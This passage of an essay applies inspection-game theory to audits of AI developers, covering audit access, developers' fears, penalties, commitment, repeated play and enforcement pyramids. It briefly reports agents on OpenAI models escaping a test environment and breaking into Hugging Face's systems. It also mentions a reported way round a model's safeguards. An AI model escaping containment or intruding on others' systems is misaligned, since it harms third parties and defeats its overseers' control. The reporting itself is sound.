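# Repeated audits between regulators and AI developers: can trust last under mutual suspicion?

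## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A regulator usually cannot see whether a firm is following a rule. Inspectors cost money, so the regulator checks some firms some of the time and returns later. The firm learns from each visit how often inspectors come and what happens when they do. Tax authorities, environmental agencies and workplace-safety offices have worked this way for decades, and game theorists have built many models of it. The question here is what happens to this relationship when each side starts out doubting the other. Repeated inspection might settle into a pattern where the firm mostly breaks the rule and the regulator expects nothing better. Certain rules, reputations and flows of information might prevent that.

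The regulator decides whether to inspect and what penalty follows; some papers call it the inspector or the principal. The firm is the party under inspection, and a developer is a firm that builds AI models. An inspection is any costly check of compliance. An audit is a structured inspection by a tax authority or by a third-party auditor, a body that is neither the regulator nor the firm.

AI developers are a hard case because they know much more about their models than anyone outside. A company can run a powerful model internally for months before it sells anything, without having to tell anyone outside. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reviewed the main European and American laws and bills of 2025 and found that regulators have no reliable, independent way to learn which internal systems exist or what they can do. California's SB 53, for example, requires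 developers to submit confidential risk summaries but not the test data behind them, and does not set up an independent check on the summaries. Nuclear plants, by comparison, have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular because regulators need information to oversee developers, but only oversight could compel developers to provide it.

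Audits also take time and skilled people. In July 2026 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the only outside investigation was carried out by three researchers over six days in OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, set in advance, and could not query the main model involved. Newer audits are larger. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes a team of six from the auditor Apollo Research that is to spend four months inside OpenAI. Qualified people are scarce, however, and Hatheway (2026) says in an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the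 companies that build them.

Suspicion seems to increase the access an auditor needs. Goyal and colleagues ran experiments that varied an auditor's access to a model's internals, number of queries and computing power. For estimating whether a small classifier treats two groups differently, queries and computing power mattered more than access to the internals. For detecting whether a developer had substituted the model's answer to a different input, that access was decisive. The experiments used toy classifiers, so the result may not carry over to large models. If it does, an auditor who trusts the developer's answers can test the model from outside, but one who suspects tampering needs the kind of access that developers least like to give.

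### What each side fears

The regulator fears concealment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely lets outsiders tell whether a company softened or withheld bad test results. In a June 2024 open letter, covered in Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. The terms of recent audits have not eased the fear. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that under OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors, the company in many cases approves each member of the research team and can choose which staff they speak to. That is weak evidence of concealment, because a developer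 with nothing to hide might ask for the same terms to protect its trade secrets, and an outsider has little information to tell the two kinds of developer apart.

Developers worry about what will happen to them after they give auditors access, and the most ordinary worry is leaks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 report on negotiations between auditors and AI companies, said that Anthropic and OpenAI feared auditors working on their premises could carry proprietary information to rivals. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the material companies guard most closely can overlap with what an auditor needs to judge a model's risk. Anthropic, too, extends trust according to past record. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve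 reports from new firms until a working relationship exists.

Findings about a model's flaws can also lead to punishment. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by shutting both down for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributed the order to a reported method of getting around the model's safeguards, which the company had tested with the US government and others in the weeks before launch. The company called the flaw narrow and objected that the process was neither transparent nor grounded in technical facts. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had first asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the model or withdraw it, and that he had declined. The restrictions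 were temporary. The report that alarmed officials apparently came from Amazon, which had access to the model, so this is not a clear case of a firm being punished for its own candour. But any developer deciding how much to show outsiders now knows that a single finding can quickly take a product off the market.

The last fear is that officials will use what they learn, or the power to inspect, for political ends. The government published neither the June order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out, given that the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. The speculation remains unconfirmed, and secrecy makes it hard to dispel. The administration was secretive again in August, when it told a few invited firms that it would not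 publish its framework for voluntary model reviews. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that other firms might stay out because they knew too little about it. Eastland writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that members of the administration, for their part, distrusted the ideological leanings of the groups best placed to do the audits.

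The Hugging Face investigation shows how these fears can influence an audit. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood Research, the two nonprofits behind the report, said they had weighed the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this shaped their judgment calls in drafting and redacting. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from redactions of nonpublic information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions in response to OpenAI's feedback. Still, a suspicious reader who learns that they weighed this risk will discount the report somewhat, including the parts that clear the company.

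Most theoretical papers assume a single regulator who both inspects and punishes. With AI developers, those powers are often split. Private auditors can inspect but cannot fine anyone, while governments can order a model withdrawn, so the papers' results need some adapting before they apply to AI.

### Six terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. An *inspection game* is a game in which the firm gains from violating only if nobody checks, and the regulator gains from checking only if there is a violation to find. A passenger without a ticket and a ticket inspector are playing one. (Its solution, when the two sides meet once, leaves some violation in place.)

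An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. When everyone at a concert is standing, nobody sees better by sitting down, even if everyone would prefer that all sat. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* adds that in equilibrium the players' beliefs about each other are correct. In a *low-compliance equilibrium*, where the firm mostly violates and the regulator expects it to, the regulator is therefore right to be suspicious, and better information about the firm's past would only confirm the suspicion. Leaving this equilibrium requires both sides to change what they do.

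A *mixed strategy* means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities, as when a tram company checks tickets on one tram in ten and lets a computer pick which.

The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now. Someone with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 values 100 dollars a year from now as much as 90 dollars today, and 100 dollars in two years as much as 81 dollars today. The threat of tougher inspections next year has little effect on a firm with a low discount factor, such as one that expects to run out of money by spring.

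*Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself in advance to an inspection plan and carry it out even when doing so is no longer worthwhile. An airline has commitment if it closes the gate at the posted time even when a passenger is running toward it. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, compared an inspector who commits to a random schedule with one who chooses at the same moment as the other side. The schedule is the same in both cases, but the inspected party complies for as long as any inspections remain if the inspector has committed, and sometimes violates otherwise. Keeping the commitment is difficult because, if the plan works, the inspector has to pay for visits that everyone knows beforehand will find nothing.

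A *false positive* is a finding of violation against a firm that complied. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies repeated inspections in which false positives can occur. They do harm beyond the mistaken fine because they weaken the firm's reason to comply.

### Four outcomes, and why low trust is not low compliance

Trust is the regulator's belief that the firm complies, and the regulator shows it by approving the firm or inspecting it less. Compliance is whether the firm follows the rules. A regulator may trust or distrust a firm, and the firm may or may not comply, which gives four outcomes that people often confuse.

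| Outcome | The firm | The regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Complies | Expects compliance and inspects little |
| Misplaced trust | Violates | Expects compliance and inspects little |
| Costly vigilance with compliance | Complies, at least partly because inspectors come | Doubts that the firm would comply unwatched, and inspects often |
| Mutual distrust with low compliance | Mostly violates | Expects violation, and either punishes whatever it finds or gives up on the firm |

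Justified and misplaced trust look the same from outside because both involve few inspections and no scandals, and one can turn into the other without any visible event. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) models a principal who approves an agent based on past inspections, with foreign aid as a main example. After a good inspection result, the principal keeps approving for a while without inspecting, and the agent makes no effort during that time. Quality may then fail while the approvals continue. The model also has a region of low trust where the principal neither approves nor inspects. There the agent may stop trying altogether, since no inspector will ever see an improvement.

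Costly vigilance and mutual distrust are also easy to confuse, because the regulator sounds equally wary in both. But a wary regulator can still get compliance. In an invented example, cutting a corner saves a firm 10, an inspector comes with a probability of one in five, and the fine for a violation is 100. Violating costs 20 in fines on average and saves only 10, so the firm complies whether or not the regulator thinks well of it.

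Now suppose the regulator is so convinced of guilt that it fines every firm it inspects. The inspection rate and the fine haven't changed, so the average fine is still 20, but a firm now pays it whether or not it complied. Cutting the corner still saves 10, so the firm will cut it. A firm is deterred by the difference between the penalty it expects if it violates the rule and the penalty it expects if it complies. Suspicion widens this difference when it leads the regulator to send more inspectors and let their findings decide the penalty. The difference disappears if the regulator decides the outcome beforehand or stops inspecting.

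The developers' fears above therefore matter for compliance as well as for fair treatment. A developer that expects leaks or punishment however it behaves has less to gain from behaving well. By the same reasoning, costly vigilance is tolerable for anyone who cares mainly about safety, though it lasts only as long as someone keeps paying for it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Models show what is possible when their assumptions hold, and changing one assumption can change the result. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, the principal cannot commit, and trust may rise and fall in cycles. They note that if she could commit, the cycles would disappear in the long run. Either she would inspect at a fixed rate and always approve while the agent always worked, or there would be no inspection, approval or work. We cannot tell from a model alone which assumption fits a given regulator. Whether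 game theory predicts human behaviour in general is also disputed, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* treats this question as one of the two broad philosophical issues the theory raises. Computer simulations extend the models to whole populations of firms and regulators, but their results also depend on the modeller's assumptions.

Laboratory experiments show how people choose when an experimenter sets the payoffs, including choices made out of spite or by mistake. The stakes are small compared with those for an AI developer protecting a trillion-dollar valuation.

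Field studies of taxation and environmental enforcement draw on many years of data about real firms and real penalties, but AI differs from these fields in at least one important respect. A factory or a tax return changes fairly little between inspections. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model and the software around it. A regulator may therefore learn less from an AI developer's good record last year than from a paper mill's.

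AI audits have a short history. The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, gives six companies until December 31 to hire an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors only on November 16. Outsiders had tested models before then, but usually by invitation and on terms that varied from case to case, so no series of audits under stable rules yet exists to show whether trust grows or erodes.

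## One inspection, played once: why some violation remains

In the earlier example of a firm that saves 10 by cutting a corner, the chance of inspection was one in five whatever the firm did. A real regulator pays for its inspections and decides how many to make. If it expects the firm to comply, it would rather save the money. Once the example includes that choice, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium.

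In this example, one firm and one regulator meet once and choose at the same time. Violating the rule earns the firm 10. If inspected, a violating firm also pays a fine of 40, which leaves it 30 worse off than if it had complied. An inspection costs the regulator 2, and catching a violation is worth 8 to it. Every violation also does 20 of harm, which the regulator counts as its own loss.

| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
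|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Firm 0, regulator −2 | Firm −30, regulator −14 |
| Regulator stays away | Firm 0, regulator 0 | Firm +10, regulator −20 |

In every cell of the payoff table, either the firm or the regulator would want to switch. A firm that expects an inspection complies, but a regulator that expects compliance doesn't inspect. A firm that expects no inspection violates, and a regulator that expects a violation inspects. The only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, where each side chooses at random with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two actions.

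If inspectors come with probability p, violating earns the firm 10 − 40p on average and complying earns it 0. The two are equal when p is 0.25, because the fines then cancel the gains on average. If the firm violates with probability q, an inspection brings the regulator 8q on average and costs 2, so the regulator is indifferent when q is also 0.25. At these odds the regulator loses 5 on average, a quarter of the harm of 20.

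Each side's odds depend on the other side's payoffs. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, considers the objection that people don't roll dice to make decisions. He replies that their actions only need to look random to an observer. The violation probability of 0.25 could describe a hundred firms of which 25 always violate, if the regulator can't tell which. He is more troubled by the objection that an indifferent player has no positive reason to choose exactly the equilibrium odds, and that if one side drifts away from them, the other responds and the equilibrium collapses. So 0.25 is better read as a level that behaviour gets pushed back towards than as a forecast for one firm.

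### Why a higher fine may change nothing

If the fine doubles to 80, the firm is indifferent when 10 − 80p = 0, so p falls to 0.125 and the regulator inspects half as often. The violation rate stays at 0.25 because it depends only on the regulator's inspection cost of 2 and its gain of 8 from catching a violation. The regulator's average loss also stays at 5, because catching fewer violations offsets the savings from fewer inspections.

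Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, made this argument about crime in general. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating the police like the weather, as a fixed risk that doesn't react to what people do. He accepted that a harsher penalty reduces violations for a while, but the police then notice that they are finding less and patrol less, and violations return to the old level. He applied the same reasoning to regulated industries and to rewards for good behaviour, which in his model also reduce enforcement but not violations. He concluded that reducing violations requires changing the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring.

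If an inspection in the example costs 1 instead of 2, the violation rate falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The quality of inspections matters as well. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out a general form of the game and also finds a single, mixed equilibrium. It includes a parameter that can represent how efficient inspections are. If inspectors notice only half of the violations they visit, the probabilities of inspection and violation in the example both double to 0.5.

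Tsebelis had little evidence that the paradox holds outside the model. He cited as indirect support a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. But with poor data, the research would be inconclusive even if penalties did deter crime. Legislatures also tend to raise penalties when crime rises, as he pointed out himself, which makes any simple correlation between the two hard to interpret. Laboratory experiments are a better test because they can change the fine while keeping everything else fixed.

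The main theoretical reply, *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992), showed that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. Even when both sides move at once, it holds only if the choices are discrete, such as inspecting or not inspecting, and the change in payoffs is small enough. Size matters in the example because the firm gains 10 from violating. With a fine of 8, it would always violate, even if inspection were certain. Raising the fine to just above 10 cuts violations from 100% to 25%, and further increases don't reduce them any more.

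In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) answered his critics with two more models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more than two strategies. In both, penalties again changed only police behaviour. *Does Punishment Matter?* reworked his game using mostly British research and concluded instead that harsher penalties may affect offending, though their effect is less certain than the effect of rewarding people who obey the law.

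### The tax authority as a player

Taxation is a clear case in which higher fines do reduce violations. Economists following Gary Becker had studied tax evasion as a gamble by the taxpayer against a fixed chance of an audit. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, made the IRS, the US tax authority, a player with aims of its own. In their model, a taxpayer has a high or low income and reports one or the other. The IRS sees the report and decides whether to pay for an audit, which always reveals the taxpayer's true income. Some taxpayers are honest out of habit, and the rest cheat if they expect to gain from it.

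Suppose that high earners owe 30, low earners owe 10, the fine for a false report is 20 and an audit costs 5. Only reports of low income are worth auditing. Auditing a false one brings in 20 in unpaid tax and 20 in fines, so audits break even when one low report in eight is false. Strategic taxpayers cheat up to that point. If the fine rises to 40, auditing a false report brings in 60, and the break-even share falls to one in twelve. If taxpayers are indifferent to risk, the share of low reports audited also falls, from one in two to one in three.

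Evasion falls here because the authority keeps the fine. A higher fine makes catching each evader more valuable, so auditing is worthwhile even when fewer people cheat. When Graetz and colleagues instead assumed that the authority cares only about how much hidden income it uncovers, evasion no longer depended on the fine, which is Tsebelis's result. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) likewise calls his result misleading for tax evasion, arguing that the two sides' payoffs are not independent.

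The paradox therefore seems to hold for a regulator that chooses its inspections freely, gains nothing extra from a larger fine, and already has fines big enough to deter a firm that knows it will be inspected. When any of these conditions fails, fines can matter a great deal.

In the tax model, if more taxpayers become willing to cheat, total evasion stays the same because each of them cheats less often. This holds as long as there are enough strategic taxpayers for audits to be profitable. But if the authority cannot afford the audit rate at which cheating stops paying, every strategic taxpayer with high income cheats. Graetz and colleagues attribute this collapse largely to the model having only two income levels. In a related model with a range of incomes, where taxpayers choose how much to hide, a tight budget leads them to hide more, but compliance falls less drastically.

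### What a promise to inspect is worth

All of these results assume that the regulator decides each time whether an inspection is worth the cost. Suppose instead that it can commit publicly to inspecting with probability 0.26. Violating now earns the firm 10 − 0.26 × 40, or −0.4 on average, so it complies every time. The regulator spends 0.52 on average and suffers no harm, whereas without the commitment it lost 5. It inspects barely more often than before, and the firm still averages 0.

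Maschler had this idea while working on arms control and described it in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (1966). He noted that only the inspector can make such an announcement, by publishing the odds of a visit, because a party that has already promised to comply cannot openly threaten to break its word.

An announcement helps only if the regulator wants compliance. Von Stengel's formal condition is that, at the announced inspection rate, the inspector must do better when the other side complies than when it violates. An agency in the example that counted its catches but ignored the harm would not meet this condition. At an inspection rate of 0.25, it would gain 1.5 on average from a firm that always violates and lose 0.5 on one that always complies. Its best plan would be to announce a rate just below 0.25 and gain from the violations. A regulator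 that depends on fines for its budget might be in a similar position.

Keeping the promise is harder, because visits to a firm that complies find nothing. A regulator that skips today's visit saves 2, and if nobody can observe its actual odds of inspecting, it can skip tomorrow's as well. The firm can work this out in advance, so it ignores the announcement, and both sides are back at 0.25 and 0.25. For this reason, Graetz and colleagues did not let the tax authority in their model announce an audit plan, calling such plans "empty threats". Universal compliance can never be an equilibrium in their model, because it would end auditing.

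Tsebelis and his critics also disagree on this point. He claimed that his result still holds when a fully rational police force faces a public that simply reacts to it. He argued that if the police patrol more than the equilibrium rate, violations stop, and then the police want to patrol less. This argument works only if the police can then reduce their patrols. If they are committed to the higher rate, violations stay at zero.

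So a regulator needs some way to ensure that it loses something when it skips an inspection, or that others can see it did. Von Stengel describes the inspector's device as a roulette wheel whose odds others can verify, and suggests that a treaty could fix an overall inspection frequency and a public method of drawing lots. The regulator could also find a use for inspections that turn up nothing. In the 1980s the IRS ran line-by-line audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, mainly to learn which kinds of return it should audit in future. These audits were useful even when the return was clean, so the agency had a reason to carry them out whether or not it caught anyone.

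### Several periods and a limited number of visits

The theory of inspection games began with games played over several periods. Dresher (1962), in the RAND memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The other side can count the inspections, so it knows how many are left. Maschler's work on announcements extended this model, and the approach later spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

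Von Stengel solved a general version by recursion. Each period is a small game like the one in the table above, except that some cells contain the value of the game that remains. If the inspector visits and the other side complies, for instance, they go on to a game with one fewer period and one fewer visit. If the inspector catches a violation, the game ends. Solving the shortest games first gives the values needed to solve the longer ones.

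In one example, a regulator can make one visit over three periods, and a firm plans one violation. The firm gains 1 if the regulator misses the violation and loses 1 if the regulator catches it. The regulator loses 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, because even a caught violation means that deterrence has failed. Von Stengel's formulas give an inspection probability of 1/4 in the first period. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/3 in the second period and to 1 in the third.

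Without commitment, the firm violates in the first period with probability 0.4, and the regulator's expected loss over the whole game is 0.8. If the regulator commits to the same inspection odds, the firm complies until the regulator has used its inspection. The regulator has an even chance of using it in one of the first two periods, after which the firm violates without risk of being caught, so the expected loss is 0.5. The firm expects to gain 0.5 in both cases. Commitment removes more than a third of the regulator's loss without any extra inspections, but it can't deter violations once the inspection is used.

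How soon an inspector should use up its visits depends on what happens to a violator it catches. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, imagine a company with truckloads of toxic waste that it can dump in a river or pay to dispose of legally. A company caught dumping pays a penalty and can try again the next day. With twenty loads, twenty days, a single inspection and legal disposal costing half as much as the penalty, the inspector should visit on the first day with probability 1/2. In Von Stengel's game, a violator who gets caught also loses every later chance to violate, so a small risk of inspection is enough to deter. With the same balance between gain and loss, the probability of a first-day visit is only 1/21.

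### Playing it again

In an exchange published as *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), William Bianco objected to Tsebelis that police and public meet more than once, so the right model is a repeated game. Regulators and firms also meet repeatedly, and a firm that expects to see the same inspector next year might behave better than one that doesn't.

Repeating the game need not change the outcome, however. Suppose that in every period the firm violates with probability 0.25 and the regulator inspects with probability 0.25, whatever happened before. The firm then gets no better treatment tomorrow by complying today, and the regulator can't make the firm more careful tomorrow by inspecting more today. Each side therefore faces the one-period game again and has no reason to depart from its one-period odds. Playing the one-period equilibrium forever is thus an equilibrium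 of the repeated game, with the same loss of 5 in each period.

The position is worse if both sides know which inspection will be the last. The last round is a one-period game, so its odds are 0.25 and 0.25 regardless of what came before. Good behaviour in the second-to-last round therefore can't be rewarded, so that round is also a one-period game, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Von Stengel proves a related result for his game with limited visits, where each side's payoff is the same in every equilibrium. If no round is known to be the last, better equilibria can exist, but only if at least one side bases its behaviour on the other's past record.

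## Repeated play: retaliation, forgiveness and inspection by past record

In the last section's example, the regulator can't threaten the firm with a future worse than the one-period equilibrium. The firm averages 0 in that equilibrium, and however harsh the regulator becomes, the firm can still earn 0 by complying, whether or not inspectors come. A firm will care about its record only if a good record earns it something it could lose.

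Theorists have proposed two such rewards. A regulator can treat firms with good records flexibly, which lowers their compliance costs, or inspect them so rarely that they get away with breaking the rule. Although the second reward allows violations, it can get some compliance from firms that fines alone would never deter.

### Flexible treatment as a reward

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) treats enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains in any single round by exploiting the other, though both would be better off if neither did. In each round, the firm either complies in good faith or evades. The regulator either enforces every rule to the letter or is flexible, overlooking trivial breaches and accepting cheaper ways to reach the same goal.

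Scholz based his example on two pollution cases in California. In one district, a company and the agency agreed on a change in production that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, and cost less. In another, a company fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it badly. Scholz gave rough yearly figures for these two outcomes and made up figures for the other two.

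| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million, emissions fall by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million, emissions fall by 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million, emissions fall by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million, emissions fall by 75 tons |

Whatever the other side does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes another 25 tons by being strict. If they meet only once, the firm therefore evades and the regulator is strict, although both would be better off if the firm complied and the regulator were flexible.

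Here the regulator gains by being strict with a firm that has already complied, whereas in the last section it was tempted to save the cost of visiting a firm it trusted. For instance, it could let the company pay for its own method and then demand the scrubber as well. Both sides in the California case worried about being exploited. The company reported its progress in formal letters, which officials would discuss only by phone and off the record.

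### How patient the firm must be

The firm's payoff is T (temptation) if it evades a flexible regulator, R (reward) if it complies with a flexible one, P (punishment) if it evades a strict one, and S (sucker) if it complies with a strict one, where T > R > P > S. The simplest way to use the firm's record is permanent retaliation. The regulator stays flexible until it detects an evasion and is then strict forever, so from then on the firm always evades too and earns P in every round.

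A firm that evades once gains T − R straight away. With probability d the regulator detects it, and from the next round on the firm earns P instead of R. With a discount factor of δ, the loss of R − P in the next round is worth δ(R − P) now, the loss in the round after that δ²(R − P), and so on. The sum δ + δ² + δ³ and so on equals δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation can therefore last if

T − R ≤ d × δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P).

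Suppose T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1. The gain from evading and the loss in each later round are both 2, so the condition simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + d). If the regulator detects every evasion, the firm needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. If the regulator detects one evasion in five, the firm needs about 0.83. Scholz put the yearly discount factor of an average industrial company at about 0.8, based on what it pays for capital. With one round a year, such a company would comply in the first case, but in the second it would fall just short of the threshold and evade.

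The discount factor also includes the chance that there will be another round, so a firm that expects a new law to end the arrangement next year has little reason to protect its record. Slow detection also lowers the discount factor. If the regulator needs two years instead of one to find out what the firm did, each round lasts two years, and an annual discount factor of 0.8 becomes 0.64 per round.

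Scholz used a second example, based loosely on workplace safety, to see what makes cooperation easier. At first, the firm needed a discount factor of at least 0.67 to cooperate. This threshold fell to 0.23 when flexible treatment cut the firm's compliance costs by 10%. It rose to 0.92 when the agency got better at monitoring firms that were already cooperating, which raised their costs by about 1.6%. The closer monitoring took away some of the freedom from supervision that was part of their reward for cooperating.

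Fines helped only through the reductions that the firm got for good behaviour and under flexible enforcement. In Scholz's example, an evasive firm facing a strict agency expected to pay $1,000, but changing that figure would not affect the firm's choice as long as the reductions stayed the same. Only the difference between the penalties mattered in the first section's invented example too.

### False positives and the need to forgive

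Under permanent retaliation, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Suppose the regulator has a 5% chance in each round of wrongly finding a complying firm in violation. Cooperation then breaks down after 20 rounds on average, and has only a 36% chance of surviving that long. After the breakdown, the firm evades and the regulator punishes it forever, even though the firm had always complied before the false finding.

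The errors also weaken the incentive to comply before the breakdown, because a firm that expects to lose its good standing eventually, whatever it does, has less reason to protect it. If an evader faces a 20% chance of a finding, adding a 5% chance of a finding against a complier raises the discount factor the firm needs to keep complying from 0.83 to 0.91.

The best-known forgiving strategy is tit for tat. The regulator starts out flexible and then does whatever the firm did in the previous round, so one round of compliance restores good relations. Scholz took the strategy from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had game theorists submit strategies and played them against each other by computer in matches of about 200 rounds. Tit for tat, which never evaded first, retaliated at once and forgave quickly, consistently did better than its rivals.

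Quick forgiveness weakens deterrence, because a firm can evade in one round and make up for it in the next. If S is 0 in the example above, a firm that alternates earns 5 and then 0, while a firm that always complies earns 3 in each round. The firm prefers to comply only if its discount factor is at least 0.67, compared with 0.5 under permanent retaliation. If the regulator detects only one evasion in five, tit for tat fails to deter evasion however patient the firm is, because the firm gains 2 by evading and loses at most one-fifth of 3 on average.

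Punishment therefore has to last longer when detection is poor, but it need not last forever. For a firm with a discount factor of 0.95 and the same error rates as before, 20% and 5%, fifteen rounds of strict enforcement after each finding are enough to deter evasion. Good relations then last 20 rounds on average before the next 15 rounds of strict enforcement, so the two sides cooperate about 57% of the time. That is a poor result for a firm that never evades while relations are good, but permanent retaliation would eventually end cooperation entirely.

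Another reason Scholz rejected permanent blacklists was that a firm already on one has no incentive to reform, though he accepted that they would do more to discourage occasional cheating. A regulator that starts out among hostile firms needs to offer them a way off the list.

Scholz also described how cooperation might grow from such a start. Firms keep their habits until something makes them reconsider, such as poor results or a competitor doing better. They then choose the cheaper strategy more often than not, perhaps just by copying other firms. Strict enforcement may dominate at first because there are few cooperative firms to copy. If firms choose the cheaper strategy nine times out of ten, about 90% of them eventually cooperate. So in this model initial suspicion fades if the regulator forgives, firms care enough about the future and the rules stay stable long enough for firms to learn.

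### The enforcement pyramid

Tit for tat gives a regulator only two responses, cooperation and retaliation. In their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid instead. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes the pyramid as a ladder of sanctions with coercion as the last resort, and as arguably the most influential recent model of enforcement. The regulator always begins at the bottom, with persuasion and appeals to the firm's sense of responsibility. If these fail, the regulator moves up through warnings and fines towards measures such as revoking a licence. When the firm starts to comply, the regulator moves back down.

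Intermediate penalties make the regulator's threat more believable. A regulator whose only sanction is closing the factory is unlikely to use it over a late report, and the firm knows this. Intermediate penalties also reduce the harm done by errors. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, noted that firms and agencies sometimes mistake each other's actions for bad faith, and that moderate penalties may help them restore cooperation sooner after a minor conflict. In the earlier example, a 5% error rate does much less damage if a mistaken finding leads to a warning letter than if it leads to fifteen rounds of strict enforcement. But the maximum penalty must still outweigh whatever a firm could gain from cheating.

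Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* calls regulators "Benign Big Guns" when they can speak softly because they have severe penalties and many lesser ones in reserve. It notes that accounts based on self-interest and those based on social norms were converging on the advice that regulators should be tough or forgiving depending on what the firm does. That convergence from such different starting points gives the advice some support, but only from theory.

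One disputed claim is that the threat of severe penalties makes persuasion work better. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research on resistance to governments, in which nonviolent campaigns succeeded twice as often as armed ones and did worse when a violent faction fought alongside them. Campaigns against governments are very different from disputes over a pollution scrubber, so this is weak evidence about fines, but it does count against the claim as a general rule.

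### When the regulator spoils the arrangement

The analysis so far has assumed that the regulator keeps its side of the bargain. With the payoffs in the California table, the regulator needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to prefer cooperation. But Scholz found that the regulator may take back the reward without openly breaking its word.

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 firms with $10,000 and starts by spending $80 on each cooperative firm and $100 on each evasive one. When 40 firms cooperate, it has $800 left over. It might put this money back into enforcement, spending $85 on each cooperative firm and $110 on each evasive one. If it keeps doing this, each firm will face $100 of enforcement once they all cooperate, as much as when they were all evading. No firm gains by evading alone, because the regulator could then concentrate its spare resources on that firm. The firms could escape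 only by resisting together. To avoid this, the regulator has to spend the savings on something other than inspections.

Politics can also remove the threat. If flexibility wins the agency political support worth more to it than 25 tons of pollution, it will be flexible whatever the firms do, and they will all evade. Scholz called this the enforcement equivalent of capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it regulates.

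An agency's forgiveness also gives a firm less reason to cooperate when another authority can still punish it. In his later article, Scholz warned that one prosecutor intent on deterrence can undermine a firm's reason to cooperate with any of the agencies that oversee it. An AI auditor's promise of a fair hearing has the same weakness because it does not bind the government.

### Light inspection as a reward

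American environmental agencies in the 1980s seemed to get far more compliance than their fines could explain. In a survey of the research, *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, Heyes (2000) gives Connecticut as a typical example. In an average year the state recorded 800 violations and imposed 21 penalties averaging $221, which comes to less than $6 per known violation.

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation based on firms' records. In his model, the agency divides firms into a lenient group, with few inspections and low fines, and a strict group, with many inspections and high fines. It moves a firm from the lenient group to the strict one when an inspector finds a violation. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has some chance of returning to the lenient group.

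In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the idea in the laboratory with the following numbers.

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection per period | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine per period for a violator | 10 | 150 |
| Effect of an inspection | A violator moves to the strict group | A complier returns with probability 0.9 |

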